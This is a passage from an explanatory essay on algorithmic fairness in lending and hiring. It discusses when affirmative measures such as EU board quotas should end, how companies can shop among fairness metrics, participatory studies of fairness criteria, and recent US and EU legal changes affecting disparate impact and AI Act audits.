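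Justice Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result, thought the ruling fitted *Grutter*'s timetable because the first students it affected would graduate in 2028. Justice Sotomayor, who dissented, objected that racial inequality would not end on a predictable schedule. The ruling also had other grounds, including the harm to applicants who did not benefit from the preferences. But it made it hard for universities to define when the preferences should end, because a threshold precise enough to check looked like a quota and a vaguer one could not be checked.

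EU law allows numerical targets for the balance of sexes on company boards. Under the directive, published on EUR-Lex, countries choose one of two targets for large listed companies: the underrepresented sex must hold at least 40% of non-executive director seats or 33% of all director seats. A company that misses its target must compare candidates using criteria it set in advance. If two are equally qualified, it must prefer the one from the underrepresented sex, except where unusual circumstances favour the other. Countries must penalise companies that ignore these procedures, but a company that follows them and still misses the target should face no penalty.

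These duties end for each company when it reaches the target. Countries that already met a lower standard in December 2022, such as 30% of non-executive seats, may suspend the selection rules, but the rules return within six months if a country falls below that standard. The Commission must review the directive by the end of 2030 and every two years after that, and consider whether progress is sustainable. The directive expires on 31 December 2038 unless the EU extends it.

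Many governments were slow to pass the necessary laws, which were due in December 2024. In *MEPs call for more action for gender equality on company boards* (2025), Soler reports that the Commission opened proceedings against 17 countries. Cyprus Mail's *EU rebukes Cyprus over gender imbalance in companies* (2026) says that nine of them, including Austria and Poland, later got two months to comply or risk going to court. In *Women at the top, two thirds of countries in compliance*, Melis reports that 18 of the 27 member states had rules in place shortly before the June 2026 deadline.

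Results also vary between countries. Women held 39.6% of board seats in countries with binding quotas in 2024, according to Soler, while EU Reporter gives an average of 34% for the largest listed companies across the EU. This comparison may overstate the effect of quotas, because countries that already support women's careers may be more willing to pass quotas. In *Wie Frauen mehr Kontrolle übernehmen sollen* (2026), Martinek reports that Austria raised its quota for supervisory boards from 30% to 40% on 30 June, when women's average share was 31.7%. In October, Nieuws.nl's *Weinig groei in vrouwelijke bestuurders bij beursbedrijven* (2026) reported that the number of women directors at Dutch listed companies was hardly rising.

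### What a stopping rule needs

Suppose the government in the earlier example introduces the quota and the training programme together. If the training works as forecast, companies would appoint 410 women in the eighth year even without the quota, so the quota could end then. If the training is half as effective, companies would not appoint that many women without the quota until the fifteenth year. A quota that expired after ten years would last longer than needed in the first case but end too soon in the second, when the number of women appointed would fall from 400 to 350.

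A condition such as "until companies would appoint 400 women anyway" suits both cases, but it could keep a failing measure in place forever. In Coate and Loury's patronizing equilibrium, a rule requiring equal hiring rates discourages the disadvantaged group from training. If a government kept the rule until the groups' qualifications converged, the rule would never end. A measure therefore needs a review date as well as a condition, and if it has made no progress by that date, the authority should have to change or end it.

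The condition for ending a measure should depend on a quantity that the measure does not fix directly. While a quota is in force, women's share of board seats is weak evidence of what companies would do without it. Austria's average of 31.7% under a 30% quota is what we would expect if most companies appointed only as many women as the law required, although companies may vary widely around that average. It would be more useful to know how often the preference for women decided an appointment. Ending the preference would matter a great deal if it decided 30 of every 100 appointments, but very little if it decided one.

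Whether a measure is still needed is easier to find out for an algorithm than for a board. Suppose a bank requires a credit score of 620 from most applicants but only 600 from the disadvantaged group. Each year it can count how many of the group's approved applicants scored below 620. If the number falls from 120 in 1,000 to 10 in 1,000, the lower threshold has become almost redundant, and the bank has learned this without having to remove it. The count cannot show whether fewer people would apply or try to improve their credit if the lower threshold were gone.

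The threshold has to allow for chance. If companies appoint 100 directors a year and each has a 35% chance of being a woman, at least 40 will be women in about one year in six. Requiring 40% in two consecutive years reduces the chance of a false pass to about 3%. Percentages are even less reliable for a single board. Under the directive's rounding rules, a board with four non-executive directors meets the 40% target with one woman and would miss it if she left.

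After a measure ends, someone has to keep checking whether the gap returns, starting with new appointments or loan approvals, since board membership changes slowly. The threshold for bringing the measure back should be lower than the threshold for ending it, for example 35% instead of 40%, so that small random changes do not keep switching it on and off. The EU directive's selection rules can return if a country falls below the required level, but only until the directive expires. Its reporting duties expire on the same day, so unless national laws keep them, regulators could lose the figures they need to see whether women are losing seats.

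## Who chooses the criterion, and how can it be enforced?

The most serious practical objection to letting fairness criteria vary is that a bank allowed to choose its own criterion can pick one it already passes. The bank in the first worked example approved 80% of repayers in both groups, and its approved applicants repaid at the same rate in both. It could publish those two results and omit that it approved 50% of one group and 20% of the other.

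Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant. They trained a model to predict how much health care people in a US survey would use, and calculated 12 metrics by race. Four suggested bias against white people and the other eight against Black people, so an analyst could have argued for either. Similarly, Amsterdam's welfare model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by three measures and Dutch applicants by a fourth.

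### Other ways to get a passing score

Analysts also choose which groups to compare. Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes and an algorithm that treated everyone alike. Some attributes still seemed to show bias by chance. At the usual 5% significance level, analysts would expect about 50 false positives among 1,000 attributes, and could report whichever ones supported their argument.

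*One Model Many Scores* (2023) measured how much such choices change the fairness scores of models that predict public health insurance coverage. An analyst could compare each racial group separately or combine all minorities, keep or drop the smallest groups, and use the full data or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles alone. This gives 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to evaluate the same model. Each evaluation produced an equalized odds gap between 0 (no gap) and 1. For 94.5% of the 61,440 models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart.

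Very small groups probably explain much of that spread, because a group with only one qualified member has a true positive rate of either 0% or 100%. The result is still a warning that an analyst could hide those groups by merging them with others to get a better score.

A developer can also retrain the model until a version passes. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites research by Ganesh and colleagues in which randomness in training made group fairness metrics vary substantially between runs. If each run has a 20% chance of passing, a developer who trains ten versions has an 89% chance of getting at least one that passes.

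Dynamic criteria offer even more choices, including the time period, the measure of welfare and the assumed effects of a decision. In the Google team's simulation, for example, the bank that followed equal opportunity could report its extra loans to the disadvantaged group and leave out the wider gap in credit scores.

### What would limit metric shopping

The most direct remedy is to take the choice away from the company. A regulator could set one criterion for consumer loans and another for hiring. The philosophical reasons for varying a criterion concern differences between domains, so they don't justify different tests for two lenders in the same market. Companies would lobby over the definitions, but none could switch criteria after seeing its own results.

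If no regulator has chosen a criterion, a company can at least commit to one before testing. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) proposes an audit in which the company must set the criterion, the protected attribute and the tolerated gap before anyone examines the data. A model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within the tolerated range.

This last condition matters because a company usually wants to find no bias, whereas a p-hacking researcher wants to find an effect. In the health care data, the gap in true positive rates by race was 12.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8. Meding and Hagendorff widened the interval to allow for testing all 134 attributes, which is the standard protection against false alarms. The wider interval ran from a gap of 33.4 points to one of 9.3 points in the other direction, so the result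 was no longer significant. A company could exploit this by testing a hundred irrelevant attributes alongside race. But if the tolerated gap were five points, the model would fail with either interval, because neither rules out a larger gap.

The company should record both its choice and its reasons, which it can state in terms of fair equality of chances. A lender that names ability to repay as the decisive factor commits itself to something like equalized odds. If it later prefers demographic parity, it has to explain why every applicant now has an equal claim to a loan.

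Meding and Hagendorff are unsure whether companies should also report the metrics they did not choose. Contradictory results can confuse readers, but they can also expose hidden moral assumptions. It seems best for companies to name one main criterion in advance and publish the results for the others, with an explanation of why those matter less.

None of this works if a company tests its model privately and then commits to a metric it already knows the model passes. An outside reviewer can prevent this by holding the test data or by using only applications that arrive after the company registers its plan. Reviewers can also find mistakes that a plan would otherwise lock in. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models, publicly registered its hypotheses on 29 October 2026, along with a list of what it would not test. In its first field test, human reviewers with a checklist found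 defects that an automated check of the questions had missed.

A fixed minimum standard could apply whichever criterion is chosen, but it has to be compatible with every permitted criterion. A rule that no group's selection rate may fall below 80% of another's would not be compatible, because even a perfect predictor would break it if 50% of one group and 20% of the other would repay. A more suitable minimum would require that, in every group, people who would succeed are clearly more likely to be approved than people who would fail. This would rule out the mortgage lender that satisfied both demographic parity and equalized odds by shortlisting 30% of everyone, regardless of whether they would repay. Such a minimum prevents only the worst abuses, so the choice of criterion still has to be justified.

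### What people choose when asked

Another proposal is to let the people affected by a system help choose its criteria. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 people without AI expertise and showed them a model that rated applicants' credit as good or bad. In sessions of almost two hours, participants picked which features the model should not discriminate on, chose a metric for each and set the largest gap they would accept.

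The researchers analysed the choices of 26 participants. Twenty used different metrics for different features, and six used the same approach throughout. The most popular metric was counterfactual fairness, which requires a prediction to stay the same if only the feature in question changes. Nobody chose demographic parity, although it is among the metrics experts use most. Participants also looked well beyond legally protected features. For example, fifteen wanted to check for bias based on whether an applicant had a telephone. For the most common pairings of feature and metric, participants accepted average gaps of about 3% to 6%, whereas experts often allow 10% or 20%.

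These results do not show that people want different criteria in different domains, because everyone judged the same credit model. Participants also had to choose a metric for each feature separately, which may have encouraged them to vary their answers. Nineteen of the 30 recruits were in their twenties, and all attended in person. The researchers left out four people who judged fairness by what information the model used rather than by its results.

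A second study let participants express views of that kind much more freely. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to turn their own ideas of fairness into criteria for a credit model, and they produced 47 criteria.

| Type of criterion | Criteria | People who made one |
|---|---|---|
| An existing metric | 15 | 8 |
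| A combination of existing metrics | 8 | 6 |
| A new measure of results | 6 | 5 |
| A rule about how the model uses information | 18 | 12 |

Ten of the 18 procedural rules would have excluded certain features, such as gender, from the model's training, an approach called fairness through unawareness. The participants' objection to being judged by gender should be taken seriously, but an expert would have to explain that other features can act as proxies for gender.

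Six participants would have accepted a model that met a set number of their criteria rather than all of them. A rule like "any three of five" would let a developer choose which two to fail, so whoever sets the rule would need to say which criteria are essential. The study covered only credit, and its sample was even smaller than the first study's.

Both studies asked individuals. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) worked with nine employees from five departments at Kiva, a US nonprofit whose website lets people lend small sums to borrowers around the world. In three workshops between December 2024 and June 2025, the employees discussed how Kiva's search results and emails should recommend loans.

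Each group of employees agreed on three indicators of fairness, but none could combine them into an overall verdict. The employees could not predict how improving one indicator would affect the others. They also disagreed about how far Kiva should steer lenders towards neglected borrowers. One employee called such steering "playing God".

One of the most popular indicators was lender conversion, the number of lenders who become regular users. The employees reasoned that lenders who keep coming back will fund more borrowers. This is plausible, but Kiva would want to increase that number even if it did not care about fairness. No borrowers or lenders took part, because of privacy rules and the difficulty of reaching borrowers in many countries. Borrowers whose loans went unfunded might have chosen an indicator less aligned with Kiva's own interests.

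People who agree on a metric can also disagree about whether a system is fair because they have different beliefs about causes. In *Implementing Causal Perception*, Álvarez (2026) simulated two loan officers who assessed the same 300 applicants. One assumed that gender directly affects credit risk, and the other assumed that it does not.

| | Officer who assumes a direct effect | Officer who assumes none |
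|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 24% | 44% |
| Men approved | 83% | 61% |
| Gap | 59 points | 17 points |

The two officers, both computer models using one old dataset, made different decisions about 65 of the 300 applicants. There was almost no reason to prefer either on accuracy, since both ranked a good credit risk above a bad one only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The size of the disagreement depends on the approval threshold, but the example shows why a company should record its causal assumptions along with its metric. Otherwise it could choose the assumptions that make its decisions look fair.

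### Group-specific thresholds in US law

A US lender could not lawfully count an applicant's gender against her, as the first officer did. Disparate treatment law also restricts attempts to help a disadvantaged group. Suppose a bank requires a credit score of 620 from group a and 600 from group b. It would refuse an applicant from group a with a score of 610 but approve one from group b with the same score and record. Race or sex would be the only reason for the difference, and the aim of helping group b would not normally excuse it.

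The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race or sex in any part of a credit transaction. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests. These laws are a serious obstacle to many of the methods in the lending models, including the usual way of achieving equalized odds, which requires each applicant's group membership at the time of the decision.

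Developers can instead use group data only in training, as Amsterdam did when it reweighted past cases. US law is less settled on this. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their racial pattern. The court said an employer needs a strong basis in evidence to do this, showing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A developer who changes a model because of its racial results might face a similar claim, although changing a model before anyone has applied is different from cancelling results people have already earned.

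Lending law used to allow more corrective measures through special purpose credit programs, which let lenders direct credit to groups that had trouble getting it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) greatly restricted these programs in a rule issued on 22 April 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. A bank that wanted a temporary lower threshold for a disadvantaged racial group would now have to use another criterion, such as low income, which would include some people outside the group and miss some within it.

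### Disparate impact since 2025

Disparate impact law is closer to a group fairness metric because it starts from unequal results. The next questions are whether the practice behind those results has a good business reason and whether another practice would serve that purpose with less harm. Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law. An executive order of 23 April 2025 directed them to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to NCLC, a consumer law group that opposes the policy.

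The 2026 lending rule, which took effect on 21 July, went further for credit. It removed the "effects test", which had been in the regulation since 1977, and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate impact claims. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already stopped looking for disparate impact and was seeking direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

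Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the law. On 29 October the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers sued to overturn the changes. The plaintiffs argue that lending discrimination persists, sometimes in new forms in AI-based products (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

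An executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and in 2015 the Supreme Court accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. Private plaintiffs can still sue under both laws. Even if federal regulators do not inspect a mortgage lender for disparate impact, the lender may still lose a lawsuit over it.

States have their own laws too. New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate impact rule in December 2025 that covers employment, housing and home lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association says the rule lets challengers use national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and doesn't require them to show that a gap between groups is statistically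 meaningful. It argues that the safest course for lenders is to consider race in their decisions, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled on these claims when Romero wrote.

The association has a point about the evidence. Census figures could make a lender look biased even if it approves 60% of applicants in every racial group, because fewer people from one group applied. The shortage of applicants might be a sign of discouraging marketing, but it doesn't show whether the lender's underwriting is biased. The claim that lenders have to consider race in individual decisions is weaker. A lender could start counting rent payments as credit history for every applicant, which might narrow the gap without treating anyone differently because of race. After *Ricci*, it is not entirely clear how far a lender can go in choosing such changes for their racial effect.

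### Contextual equality in the EU

EU equality law similarly distinguishes direct discrimination, which treats someone worse because of a protected trait, from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue that developers cannot turn this test into a fixed formula. Judges decide case by case which group suffered a disadvantage, whom to compare it with, how serious the harm is and what evidence is good enough. The three researchers call this approach contextual equality and think courts should keep that discretion.

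A British case shows how hard it would be to program a legal test for discrimination. Employees once needed two years in a job before the law protected them from unfair dismissal, and in 1985 about 77% of men and 69% of women met that condition. In 1999 the European Court of Justice said these figures did not appear to show a large enough difference to suggest sex discrimination. But it added that a smaller gap could count as evidence if it persisted over a long period, which a test on one year's data cannot detect.

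Wachter and her co-authors still want companies to give judges statistics. They recommend conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of rejected applicants with its share of accepted ones among people who are alike in some legitimate respect.

| | Women among those accepted | Women among those rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 12 of 20 (60%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| High income | 18 of 60 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
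| Everyone | 30 of 80 (37.5%) | 60 of 120 (50%) |

Suppose women make up a larger share of a lender's rejected applicants overall, but the difference disappears within each income band. A judge would then have to decide whether income is a legitimate reason for refusing these loans. The lender has an incentive to look for whatever factor makes the difference disappear, so it should have to name and defend its factors before it sees the figures.

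Under the contextual approach, honest developers may learn whether their system is lawful only after years of litigation. The approach also depends on someone bringing a case, and a rejected applicant rarely knows how other applicants fared.

For high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, the EU's AI Act will require providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. Providers will also have to take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce these biases, and use data that suits the place and setting where the system will operate. They will have to document how they measured potentially discriminatory impacts and keep dated, signed test reports.

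These duties do not yet apply because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Equality law applies in the meantime. Even after those dates, the Act will not prescribe a fairness metric or a maximum gap, so a provider could meet the documentation duties with a badly chosen metric. Some users of high-risk systems, including public bodies and lenders that score people's credit, will also have to assess possible harms to the people affected before first using a system. This assessment is closer to a dynamic criterion, although the Act does not require a numerical forecast.

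### What could an auditor check?

National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Final Rule Reshapes Fair Lending Enforcement Under ECOA* (2026) says the US change shifts lenders' legal risk from statistical outcomes to how they make and document decisions. An auditor's work would therefore differ considerably between the legal approaches.

| Approach | What an auditor could check | What would remain open |
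|---|---|---|
| US disparate treatment | Whether decisions change when only race or sex changes, whether thresholds differ by group, and why the company chose each feature | Whether a neutral rule does needless harm to a group |
| US disparate impact | Approval rates by group, the business reason for each practice, and whether another model would do the job with a smaller gap | How large a gap is too large |
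| EU indirect discrimination | Gaps among applicants who are alike in the factors the company named in advance | Whether a court would accept those factors |
| EU AI Act | Whether the provider looked for bias and feedback loops, what it measured, and when it ran each test | Whether it measured the right thing |

Dates on test reports would help auditors detect metric shopping. If a company chose its criterion in June but had run tests in April, an auditor could ask to see the April results.

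Enforcing a dynamic criterion also requires a record of the company's forecast. Suppose a bank expects a new threshold to cut the gap in average credit scores from 60 points to 50 within two years. If runtime monitoring shows that the gap is still 58 points at the end of that period, the bank should have to explain why or change the threshold. None of the four approaches requires this comparison, but a regulator could make it a condition of letting a company use a criterion based on future benefits.

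Most of these checks require knowing which group each person belongs to. US lenders must collect applicants' race for most mortgages, but they generally may not ask for it on other consumer loans, so auditors of those loans have to guess it from names and addresses. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* recommends that they document how they guessed and how accurate they expect the guesses to be.

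Wrong guesses about which group people belong to usually make bias look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 60% of one group and 50% of the other, and a fifth of the people an auditor assigns to each group belong to the other. If the errors are unrelated to who got a loan, the auditor will find approval rates of 58% and 52%, a gap of six points instead of ten. If the largest allowed gap were eight points, the lender would pass. The AI Act avoids some of this problem by letting providers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but people still have to be willing to supply it.
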